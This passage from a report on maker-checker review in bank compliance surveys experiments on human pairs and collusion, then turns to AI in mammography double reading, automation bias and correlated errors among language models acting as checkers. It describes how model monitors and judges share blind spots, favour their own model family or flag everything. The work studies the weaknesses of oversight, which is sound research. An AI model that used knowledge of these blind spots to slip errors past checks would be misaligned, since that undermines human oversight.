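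When partners expected individual feedback, each monitored about as well as a person working alone, and the pair found more than one person would. The loafing occurred only when the team shared the consequences, much as in Cheng's model.

A bank could apply this remedy inexpensively, by the standards of compliance work, by mixing test files with known answers into the approval queue and telling each reviewer how many they caught. In the experiments, however, two people monitored in parallel, whereas a checker usually works after the maker and can see that someone has finished the job. That could make the checker less careful than Cymek's participants, or more careful if the maker has a poor reputation. The participants also had no career at stake, so they may have had less reason to keep up their effort than someone who signs a file by name.

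### Two officials and one bribe

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found in an experiment with 192 participants in Munich that adding a second person made dishonesty easier. This contradicts the simple argument that a second person makes dishonesty harder because a briber has to win over two people, either of whom can refuse.

In each round, a participant playing the briber could offer an official up to 12 units of money, and the experimenter tripled the offer. The official could reject the offer, accept it and deliver the favour, or keep the money and do nothing. Delivering the favour cost the official 4 units and gave the briber 16, but took 24 from outsiders, who were either other participants or the charity Doctors Without Borders. The instructions never mentioned corruption. The same people played together for ten rounds.

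In some sessions two officials decided together. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed they could exchange text messages for a minute. If they still couldn't agree, the honest option took effect, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

| Who decides | Share of possible deals that were corrupt |
| --- | --- |
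| One official | 25% |
| Two officials, each receiving the full tripled bribe | 47% |
| Two officials who split the tripled bribe | 42% |

If each official in a pair had independently agreed to a quarter of the deals, the veto would have cut the rate to about 6%. Having to split the bribe lowered corruption a little, but deciding together raised it by much more.

The voting records show that the increase came from pairs who disagreed at first. Both officials favoured the deal from the start in 24% of cases when each received the full bribe, and in 22% when they split it. Those cases alone would have made pairs about as corrupt as single officials. In another 32% and 39% of cases, respectively, the officials disagreed at first, and 73% and 53% of those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal, even though the honest official could have vetoed it. Of the 132 statements in the messages, 56% argued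 for some strategy to make more money, and only about 12% mentioned the harm to others.

Another reason for caution is that some of the gap between 25% and 47% comes from better bargaining, and the experiment doesn't show how much comes from weaker scruples. The briber pays first and has to trust the official to deliver, so an official who keeps the bribe and does nothing counts as a failed deal, even though the official was dishonest. Pairs were better at keeping the arrangement going. They tended to turn down small bribes and reward large ones, which taught the briber to pay more.

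A later experiment, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's *Do two bribe less than one?* (2019), had the pair decide whether to offer the bribe instead, and found a different effect. Having two people made no difference when they played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Horten's *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle* reports that a third experiment, by Frank and colleagues, found more corruption with two people. Three laboratory games are too few to establish which way the effect usually goes, but they suggest that a pair is more likely to be corrupt when its members can talk, stay together and both profit, and less likely when the money must cover two people and whoever objects refuses to give in.

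Banks usually avoid some of these conditions. A checker gains nothing from a fraudulent payment unless the maker risks offering a share. In Munich, suggesting a corrupt deal was free, and nobody could be caught. Real pairs are probably much more honest than Schikora's. But when a deputy manager works in the same branch for seven years, next to the junior colleague who reviews his messages, the two are rather like officials who play ten rounds together.

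Makers and checkers are often advised to talk through their disagreements. This is sensible for honest errors, since the maker may know something that the checker doesn't. Where fraud is the concern, Schikora's result is a reason for the checker to decide before talking to the maker, and for a third person to settle disagreements. Germany has a partly similar rule for loans, under which a split vote leads to refusal or goes to a higher level.

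### Loan officers who know that someone will check

The studies described so far all took place outside banks. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) used bank records in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*. The records cover 10,568 credit ratings that 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks gave to 3,661 small businesses between 2006 and 2013.

The six banks rated clients with the same tool, on a scale from 1 (most likely to default) to 8. The tool computed a score from the client's accounts and repayment history. The loan officer then answered seven questions on topics such as the quality of management and the outlook for the business, and could override the resulting rating by giving a written reason. About three quarters of the ratings needed approval from a credit officer, who could change them. The two officers had different interests because the banks judged loan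 officers partly on how much they lent, and credit officers on the quality of the loans.

Loan officers proposed higher ratings when they knew that someone else had to approve them. Other things being equal, about one in five of these ratings was a notch higher than it would have been without approval. The credit officers who reviewed the ratings expected some of this and marked ratings down, but they reversed only about one in eight of the ratings that loan officers had raised by a notch. Their corrections averaged 0.12 of a notch across all the ratings they reviewed, while loan officers had added roughly 0.20. On that rough comparison, clients ended up with slightly higher ratings than if nobody had checked.

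The loan officers raised ratings either by overriding them or by answering the seven questions generously. Credit officers reversed about one in six overrides, which stand out in the file and come with a written reason, but they hardly ever corrected a rating because of generous answers. Inexperienced loan officers mostly used overrides, while those with more experience relied more on the questions, where they were unlikely to be corrected.

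Brown and colleagues also compared 3,889 ratings from two of the banks with later defaults, of which there were 161. Clients whom loan officers had marked up were less likely to default than their accounts alone suggested, so the loan officers' judgement was informative, even when they were writing for an approver. The credit officers' corrections had no detectable relation to default. The credit officers seem to have known that ratings tended to be too high, but not which ones. With so few defaults, however, a modest contribution from them could easily have gone undetected.

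Some other difference between the banks could explain the inflation, because at most of them either nearly all ratings needed approval or nearly none did. At the only bank with many ratings of both kinds, the effect was about half as large and no longer statistically significant once Brown and colleagues controlled for the loan officers' experience. It reappeared when they left experience out.

An analyst whose targets are based on the number of alerts closed has incentives a little like those of a loan officer. If quality control returns closures that lack a document but rarely questions the judgement that a customer's business is plausible, analysts will learn to attach the documents. The files will look better but still contain the doubtful judgements. A bank could test whether this happens by randomly varying which closures go to quality control, telling analysts in advance, and comparing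 what they write.

The Swiss records don't show whether the approval step deters loan officers from proposing bad loans. A loan officer who wants to help a friend with a failing restaurant may never enter the application, knowing that a credit officer will read it. Neither the corrections in those records nor the error counts in the hospital studies measure this deterrence.

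## Experiments in which an AI system is one of two reviewers

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). European Commission guidelines suggest this double reading, with consensus or arbitration when the readers disagree. Because radiologists are scarce, researchers have run large trials in which AI does part of the second radiologist's work.

The trials provide evidence about only one purpose of the four-eyes principle, catching honest errors, because no radiologist gains by hiding a tumour. The two main trials, both Swedish, used software from around 2021, so they are now better evidence on how to combine a person with a machine than on how well a machine can read a scan.

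### A radiologist and a machine reading separately

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, and covers 55,581 women screened there between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI system each read every scan independently, and the radiologists saw neither each other's readings nor the AI's. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. During this discussion they could see the AI's score and the areas it had marked.

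Since all three had read every scan, Dembrower and colleagues could work out what each combination of readers would have found:

| Initial readers | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

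Replacing one radiologist with the AI raised the number of cancers found by 4% and lowered recalls by 4%. It halved the radiologists' initial readings but sent 21% more scans to discussion. For every 100,000 women, radiologists would do 100,000 fewer readings and hold about 1,560 more discussions. This would save a lot of work even if a discussion took five times as long as a reading.

The table also shows that the AI failed to flag 23 of the 269 cancers, and that the first radiologist caught 15 of those 23. Together they would have missed the other 8, while two radiologists without the AI would have missed 19. By this count, the first radiologist would have missed fewer cancers when paired with the AI than with a second radiologist, although the AI alone found slightly fewer cancers than two radiologists did.

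The 269 cancers don't include any that all three readers missed, so the readers' misses appear to overlap less than they do. A bank has the same problem if it estimates its missed cases from the ones its two reviewers caught. Later diagnoses would reveal some of the cancers that all three readers missed, but they couldn't show which combination of readers was safest, because all three assessed every woman in the trial.

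The AI's objection also needed the agreement of the two radiologists who settled the case. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist, but only 4.6% of those flagged by only the AI. Among the women they recalled, 22% of those flagged by only the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by only one radiologist. The radiologists seem to have demanded much stronger evidence before acting on the AI's objection. Dembrower and colleagues suspected that knowing two colleagues had found nothing made them more likely to dismiss it. The radiologists dismissed about 1,800 scans that only the AI had flagged, and some of those may have shown cancer.

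A bank that adds a checking agent could have the same problem. If the agent objects to a closure that an analyst and a team leader have both approved, whoever settles the dispute may side with their colleagues. The bank could hide who gave which reasons, although the agent's writing may be easy to recognise.

The Stockholm hospital went on to replace one of its two radiologists with the AI in mid-2023, as Imaging Technology News (2024) reported.

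### AI that decides how many people look

The other Swedish trial, MASAI, used AI to sort scans by risk rather than as a second reader (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more.

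From the start, radiologists could see the AI's score for how suspicious a scan was. The software hid the marks showing which areas the AI had flagged, and radiologists were instructed to turn them on only after reading the scan. They could refer difficult scans to a meeting where two radiologists decided jointly.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to two radiologists without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. These cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear scan and the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The interval cancer counts below are from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

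| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers than two radiologists without it, with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range was from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists, which allowed a rate up to 20% higher, but did not show that AI support was better on this measure.

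Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. So many of the extra cancers probably would not have appeared within two years, and a few might never have caused harm.

Hernström and colleagues deliberately used the scores to prime radiologists. They wanted this "beneficial bias" to reduce false alarms on low-risk scans and missed cancers on high-risk ones. The danger is that a single radiologist, expecting to find nothing on a low-scoring scan, misses a cancer. If this had happened often, interval cancers should have risen, and they didn't. But the trial changed the scores, the marks and the number of readers at once, so it can't show whether the priming itself helped.

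The radiologists often overruled the software. They were told to recall women whose scans fell in its highest-risk group, roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. Their use of the AI may have changed over time, because the gain in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the software and perhaps came to trust it more as they learned the outcomes for recalled women.

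In a bank, the equivalent would be an agent that scores alerts, shows the score to the analyst and sends only the riskiest alerts to a second person. MASAI is good evidence that this kind of sorting can work, at least for mammograms, but not that the sorter counts as one of the two reviewers. Most women in the AI group had only one human reader because the software had assigned their scans to single reading.

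### Newer trials and official decisions

Some health authorities and professional bodies are already moving away from two human readers:

- Many Swedish regions have started to use AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.
- In Germany, the health insurer AOK (2025) reported that since July 2025 AI may provide the second reading in QuaMaDi, a mammography programme in which a second, independent radiologist used to assess every image.
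- Ten Italian scientific societies have issued guidelines under which AI decides which scans get one reading and which get two, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* reports.

The German decision puts a machine in the second reader's place, as ScreenTrustCAD did, whereas the Italian guidelines follow MASAI's approach.

It also matters which person the AI replaces. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulated replacing either reader in a programme where the second readers were more experienced and more accurate than the first. The researchers expected the programme to find fewer cancers when the AI replaced the second reader, because it lost its better reader. In compliance, too, the second reviewer is usually the senior one, so replacing that person saves the most expensive hours. But a trial in which the AI replaced an average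 reader would not show that replacing the senior reviewer is safe.

ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), a public registry entry, sets out the plan for EDITH, a trial of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The trial compares two ways of using AI with each other and with the usual reading by two experts. It assigns clinic days at random to one of these three arrangements. In the first AI arrangement, an expert reads the scan and the AI then looks for cancers the expert may have missed. In the second, the AI reads the scan first, and one or two experts then read it with the AI's result in view.

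When readers disagree about a recall in EDITH, a third expert or a panel decides. At least one person looks at every scan, and according to the registry entry, at least two people make the final decisions about cancer detection. The two-person figure presumably refers to recalls, since some scans in both AI arrangements will have only one human reader.

Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) covered the launch of the EDITH trial on 23 November. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. EDITH is due to finish enrolling women in late 2028. It will also record how readers behave, so it should eventually provide much better evidence than the current small experiments on whether the person or the AI should go first.

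### Seeing the machine's answer first

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how wrong AI suggestions affect radiologists' ratings. Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating on the screen. They believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

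| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the best group gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The AI was fictional, so better software doesn't make the result out of date. If anything, people who see an error once a month may be less watchful than people who could have seen 12 in one session.

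Suppose an agent wrongly clears 20 of a bank's 200 suspicious alerts, and a person reviews everything it clears. If the reviewer misses 10% of cases, independently of the agent, 2 of the 20 go undetected. If seeing the agent's answer makes reviewers wrong as often as the very experienced radiologists were, 11 go undetected. At the inexperienced group's rate, 16 do. These figures are only an illustration, because a wrong rating of a mammogram is not always a missed cancer. But the additional misses are all cases that the agent got wrong, which are the only ones where the second reviewer can help.

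Priming can still improve the average result. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* simulated several ways of adding AI to screening and accounted for automation bias, the tendency of readers to follow the AI. This bias made results worse when there were several readers and better when there was only one. A lone reader probably benefits from following a machine that is usually right. Screening with several readers relies on them to differ, and they probably differ less if they all follow the machine.

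This explains why a primed check can do well in a test and still be a poor second review. A bank's analysts will probably be more accurate overall with the agent's recommendation than without it. To find out whether they still catch the agent's errors, the bank has to look at the cases where the recommendation is wrong.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had nineteen veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in animal X-rays with help from an AI tool. In one arrangement, the radiologists saw the AI's findings from the start. In the other, they had to record a provisional answer first and could revise it after seeing the findings. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer.

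A bank that wants blind first answers should therefore not let the reviewer decide what happens after a disagreement. In ScreenTrustCAD, any flag automatically sent the scan to a discussion between two radiologists.

### Language models and written cases

Experiments with language models are closer to compliance work, because participants read a case and weigh several possible explanations. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025), 70 clinicians diagnosed such cases. Some saw the opinion of a GPT-based system first, and others gave their own assessment first. Both groups then received a summary of where they and the system differed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, but this difference could be due to chance. Clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%.

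The order hardly matters on these figures. But the AI was usually right, so the averages are weak evidence about cases where it is wrong and a checker is needed. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases, with ChatGPT's recommendations available. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73%, against 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those was about 23 points lower. All of the physicians had completed training in the use of AI, so a course may not be enough to make analysts good checkers.

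Both experiments used models that are now well behind the best ones. Today's models would make fewer diagnostic errors, but the physicians had trouble noticing errors, and a newer model's may be harder to notice. No comparable public experiment seems to have tested blind and primed review on bank alerts.

### Believing that someone has already looked

A reviewer can also be influenced without seeing an answer for the item under review. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 people to search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The other half were told that a robot had already inspected their boards and marked the defects it found. The robot was quite reliable but missed five defects. Of those five, people who worked alone found 4.2 on average, and people who worked after the robot found 3.3.

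Both groups inspected almost the whole surface of the boards, took similar amounts of time and rated their own effort as high. The researchers concluded that people working after the robot had probably looked less attentively. This resembles the loafing that Cymek had found in pairs of people, except that here the partner was a machine and the reduced attention didn't show in the participants' behaviour.

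This is a problem for a bank that relies on activity logs. A log could show that Ben spent eight minutes in the account's transactions even if, because the agent had already reviewed the file, he looked at the fourth cash deposit without taking it in.

### What a blind first review costs

In Fogliato's experiment, recording a provisional answer first did not lengthen the task. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to the bank's alerts. A radiologist has to look at the X-ray in either arrangement, and looking is most of the work. With an alert, most of the work may be gathering the evidence, which the bank wanted the agent to do.

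Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to review an alert from the original records without seeing the agent's draft, and 10 minutes to approve or reject the draft. With 10,200 alerts a year, blind review of all of them would take another 3,400 hours, or roughly two full-time analysts. Blind review of a random tenth would add 340 hours. It would not catch many more errors, but the bank could measure how often its analysts and its agent disagree when neither has seen the other's answer.

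Independent reviewers also disagree more often, and someone has to settle the disagreements. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated an AI second reader on 275,900 past screening cases. The share that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, but the total human workload still fell by 30% to 45% because the AI did half of the readings. At a bank where analysts already review first-level alerts alone, an AI second reviewer would replace no human work, so the disputes would only add to the workload.

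*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covers 463,094 women screened at German centres. Two radiologists read each woman's scans and could choose to use AI. One of the software's functions, a safety net, prompted radiologists to look again at scans they had already judged normal if the AI rated them highly suspicious. Most scans produced no warning. Centres found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, but the two groups may have differed in other ways because radiologists chose when to use AI.

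The safety net is triggered only when the person clears a case that the machine would not. For alerts, it would address misses and avoid arguments over innocent cases that the analyst wants to escalate. The analyst would have to do the first review without seeing the agent's conclusion, making the agent the checker.

### Why the results transfer only partly to compliance

Screening errors can often be identified later. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and registries record many of the cancers that appear after a clear scan. Gommers and colleagues could therefore count the cancers each arrangement had missed, but they did not publish the results until January 2026, about three years after the last women joined the trial.

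Programmes can also re-examine earlier scans to judge whether the reader should have seen signs of cancer. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. Radiologists who reviewed the earlier scans found visible signs of cancer on 37 of them (31%). They found nothing abnormal on the other 82, so a different reader would probably not have detected those cancers.

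A bank can rarely make either count. After it clears the café owner, it cannot check a registry two years later to find out whether the cash came from drug sales. It may learn of an investigation years afterwards, but only for customers the police pursued. The bank can measure how often the agent and the analyst agree, and may report the figure as accuracy. If both overlook the same kind of scheme, they will still agree, and the reported accuracy will be high.

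Dembrower and colleagues calibrated their AI on older scans before the trial, with the number of cancers found as the target. A bank that calibrates an agent on past alerts mostly has its analysts' decisions to go by. The agent will learn to clear the alerts they cleared, including those they were wrong to clear, so it will be a poor check on the analysts.

Another difference is the evidence the reviewers see. In every screening trial, the radiologist had the original image on the screen, and the AI only added a score or a mark. An agent that prepares a case file chooses which transactions to include and how to describe them. Reviewing that file is more like diagnosing cancer from an AI's written description of a scan, which none of the trials tested. Their favourable results apply best to an agent that reads the same records as the analyst and reaches its own conclusion, and hardly at all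 to an agent whose summary both reviewers rely on.

Tumours also don't adapt to the screening programme. A type of cancer that tends to get low scores will keep getting them at about the same rate, and the programme can discover the weakness from its interval cancers. A launderer who finds that the agent accepts a certain story about a coffee importer can reuse it and share it with others. So a miss rate that a bank measured in March, even with well-made test files, may understate the true rate by the autumn.

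## Measurements of errors shared between AI models

When one agent drafts an alert closure and another reviews it, bank staff may never read the file. The second agent is then useful only if it catches the first agent's errors. Forty years ago, engineers measured how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs, and researchers have recently begun to do the same for language models.

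### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes the 27-program experiment mentioned earlier. Students at two American universities wrote the programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. It had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

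Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The test statistic for independence was 100.51, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject it.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed occurred in programs from both universities, and the two researchers did not think the specification had caused them. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also had several of the shared faults.

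Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested the use of several program versions on only one problem. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it.

### How often models fail together

Language models probably have more in common than those students did, because developers often train them on similar text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly.

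| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The overlap can be larger still in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%. The best single model scored 90.5%.

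These percentages don't carry over directly to alerts. An alert has only two outcomes, so two agents that are both wrong about it always agree. The bank needs to measure how often both are wrong on the same alert instead.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from one called error consistency. Two models "agree" on a case if both are right or both are wrong, and the measure asks how far their agreement exceeds chance:

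> *k* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a bank gives two agents 1,000 test alerts, all of them truly suspicious. Each agent misses 100, and 55 of these are the same alerts. Both are right on 855, so they agree on 910, or 91%. If their misses were independent, both would be right on 810 and wrong on 10, so they would agree on 820, or 82%. So *k* is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. When both agents miss equally often, as here, *k* equals the error correlation *ρ* in the joint miss formula. The second agent would catch 45 of the first agent's 100 misses, compared with 90 if their misses were independent.

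A vendor could report the 91% as reassuring, even though most of it would arise by chance. The bank should also calculate *k* separately for suspicious alerts, because if it included thousands of innocent ones, the result would mostly reflect shared false alarms.

Goel and colleagues refine the measure for multiple-choice questions. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigned to each option. For a decision to clear or escalate, it gives the same result as *k*.

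### Better models and other developers

Buying the checking agent from another company may reduce shared errors but not eliminate them. In the data of Kim and colleagues, models from the same company agreed more on their errors than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm, after adjusting for accuracy and, on HuggingFace, other features. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues found the same trend when they sorted 130 models by ability and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend.

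Newer models also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

At that correlation, when one of these models is wrong, another is wrong on the same case about 60% of the time. The second model, used as a checker, would therefore catch roughly 40% of the maker's errors, even though it is right on 92% of all cases. That is well below the ideal but slightly better than the average second nurse in the planted-error trial, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

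Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap in errors between these leading models and smaller models with published parameters, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the smaller models were right on only about two thirds of the pairs. By the same arithmetic, a smaller model would catch a little over half of a leading model's errors, more than another leading model would, but it would also disagree with about a third of the correct decisions. This could be worthwhile where misses are very costly, if the bank has enough people to resolve the disagreements.

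People seem to differ from models more than models differ from each other. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a bias in how model judges rate other models' behaviour. Human raters of the same samples did not share this bias, and averaging more model judges does not remove it.

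### A model reviewing its own work

The cheapest checking agent is the same model with a new prompt. This helps with at least one problem, which is that models often fail to correct errors in their own answers that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured this blind spot at 64.5% on average and at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" reduces it by 89.3%. In these cases the model had the knowledge to find the error, so a bank could catch some of these errors by starting a fresh session and presenting the draft as someone else's work.

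More specific instructions can also help. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) replaced one general request to check a proof with several narrower ones, and smaller models came close to matching the leading models. An alert could similarly be checked with one prompt about the source of the cash and another about the trading company's owners.

But a new prompt doesn't change what the model believes. Hossain and colleagues also tested ten judges, made from five smaller models with two styles of prompt each. Judges with different prompt styles shared as many errors as judges with the same style. The average correlation was 0.206, and a standard formula turns this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

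> 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

Two versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used for training were also still correlated, at 0.36 to 0.39.

Models may also favour work from their own model family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of older models judge each other's answers. After correcting for quality, they found that judges from the same family as the answering model gave its answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that uses leading models as judges, found no strong pattern of this kind. The effect may depend on the model or the task, and it is smaller than the overlap in errors.

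*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a fresh session of the same model with a different model more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 30 items, made up of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus together found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The mixed pair still missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent. GPT-5.4 did better on the tutorials and Opus did better on the code, which is mildly encouraging for compliance files, since they are mostly text.

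The mixed pair's advantage is less certain than it looks. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, so the gain may come partly from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another developer did no better than the original model. The material was in Korean and many same-model reviews were in English, so Song's automatic scoring may have rated those reviews too low.

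### What model checkers and fixed checks do well

Shared errors are a reason to choose a checking agent carefully, but an agent also has advantages over a person. It can apply a rule to all 10,000 closures in a year, and it reads the last fifty on a Friday as carefully as the rest. The early-career nurses seem to have taken less care because they knew somebody else would look, and an agent doesn't do that.

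An AI checker is not automatically consistent. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers shown to their AI judges, the judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts. Conventional software always gives the same result for the same input, so it is usually the better checker for facts such as dates, amounts and account numbers.

*FormaFin* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) combines a small language model with conventional software to check loan covenants, the financial conditions that a borrower must keep meeting, such as limiting total debt to three times annual earnings. The language model translates each clause into a formula once, and the software then applies the formula to each new set of figures. When Hall and Eiers used such formulas to check the answers of seven language models, the formulas caught 95.6% to 99.7% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 5% of the correct answers.

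The formula itself can be wrong, because a model wrote it. Hall and Eiers therefore had two models translate each clause and used software to prove whether the two formulas always give the same result:

- Two training runs of one model agreed on 132 of 143 covenants. On these, 98.4% of the answers were right, but 19 of the formulas were wrong in some circumstances, mostly around the date when a limit took effect.
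- Models from different families agreed on only 78% to 79% of covenants, but there 99.9% to 100% of the answers were right.

A lender would send the remaining covenants to an analyst. Using a different model family therefore removed shared errors, but it raised the share of covenants sent to an analyst from about a twelfth to a fifth. Real covenants are probably harder than these, because Hall and Eiers kept only clauses that two other models had interpreted identically.

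Checking that a number appears in a source doesn't establish that it is the right number. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with questions about company filings. One question asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. The GPT agent answered 256, which a filing lists as the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. Depending on the agent, 67.5% to 81.8% of failing claims were correct figures attached to the wrong company, period, unit or concept. Similarly, a bank's software could confirm that a £12,000 deposit exists but miss that an agent put it in the wrong month, unless it also compares the dates.

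A model checker can also fail by objecting to everything. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) gave language models a checklist and asked them whether companies' financial statements were consistent. Nine of the 14 complete runs flagged at least 95% of the error-free statements. Another run flagged none of the error-free statements and still found 79% of the planted errors in realistically rounded figures. The same checklist therefore produced both a useful checker and useless ones, and a bank would need to include error-free files in its tests to tell them apart.

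### Three ways for one agent to check another

Most of these experiments gave both models the same material, just as the two analysts read one summary of the café's account. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an error in that material by altering one figure in the passage that a small model used to answer questions about company filings. The model's accuracy fell from 50% to zero, but its repeated answers agreed with each other as often as before, so checking for agreement would not have revealed the error.

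| Model | Errors caught by checking the altered passage | Errors caught by checking the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, a reasoning model | 68% | 90% |

Rajpurohit and colleagues describe these results as an upper bound. A checker that had to find the original passage itself would presumably do worse.

A bank choosing a checking agent has to decide which model to use and what to let it read. In the earlier example of 200 suspicious alerts, the first agent's summary hides the decisive fact in 10, and the agent misjudges 19 of the other 190, so it wrongly clears 29. A second agent then reviews those 29. On its own, it would also misjudge 10% of cases. The example assumes that its misjudgements have a correlation of 0.6 with the first agent's if it is the same model, and 0.4 if it is a different one. Measured correlations vary a lot.

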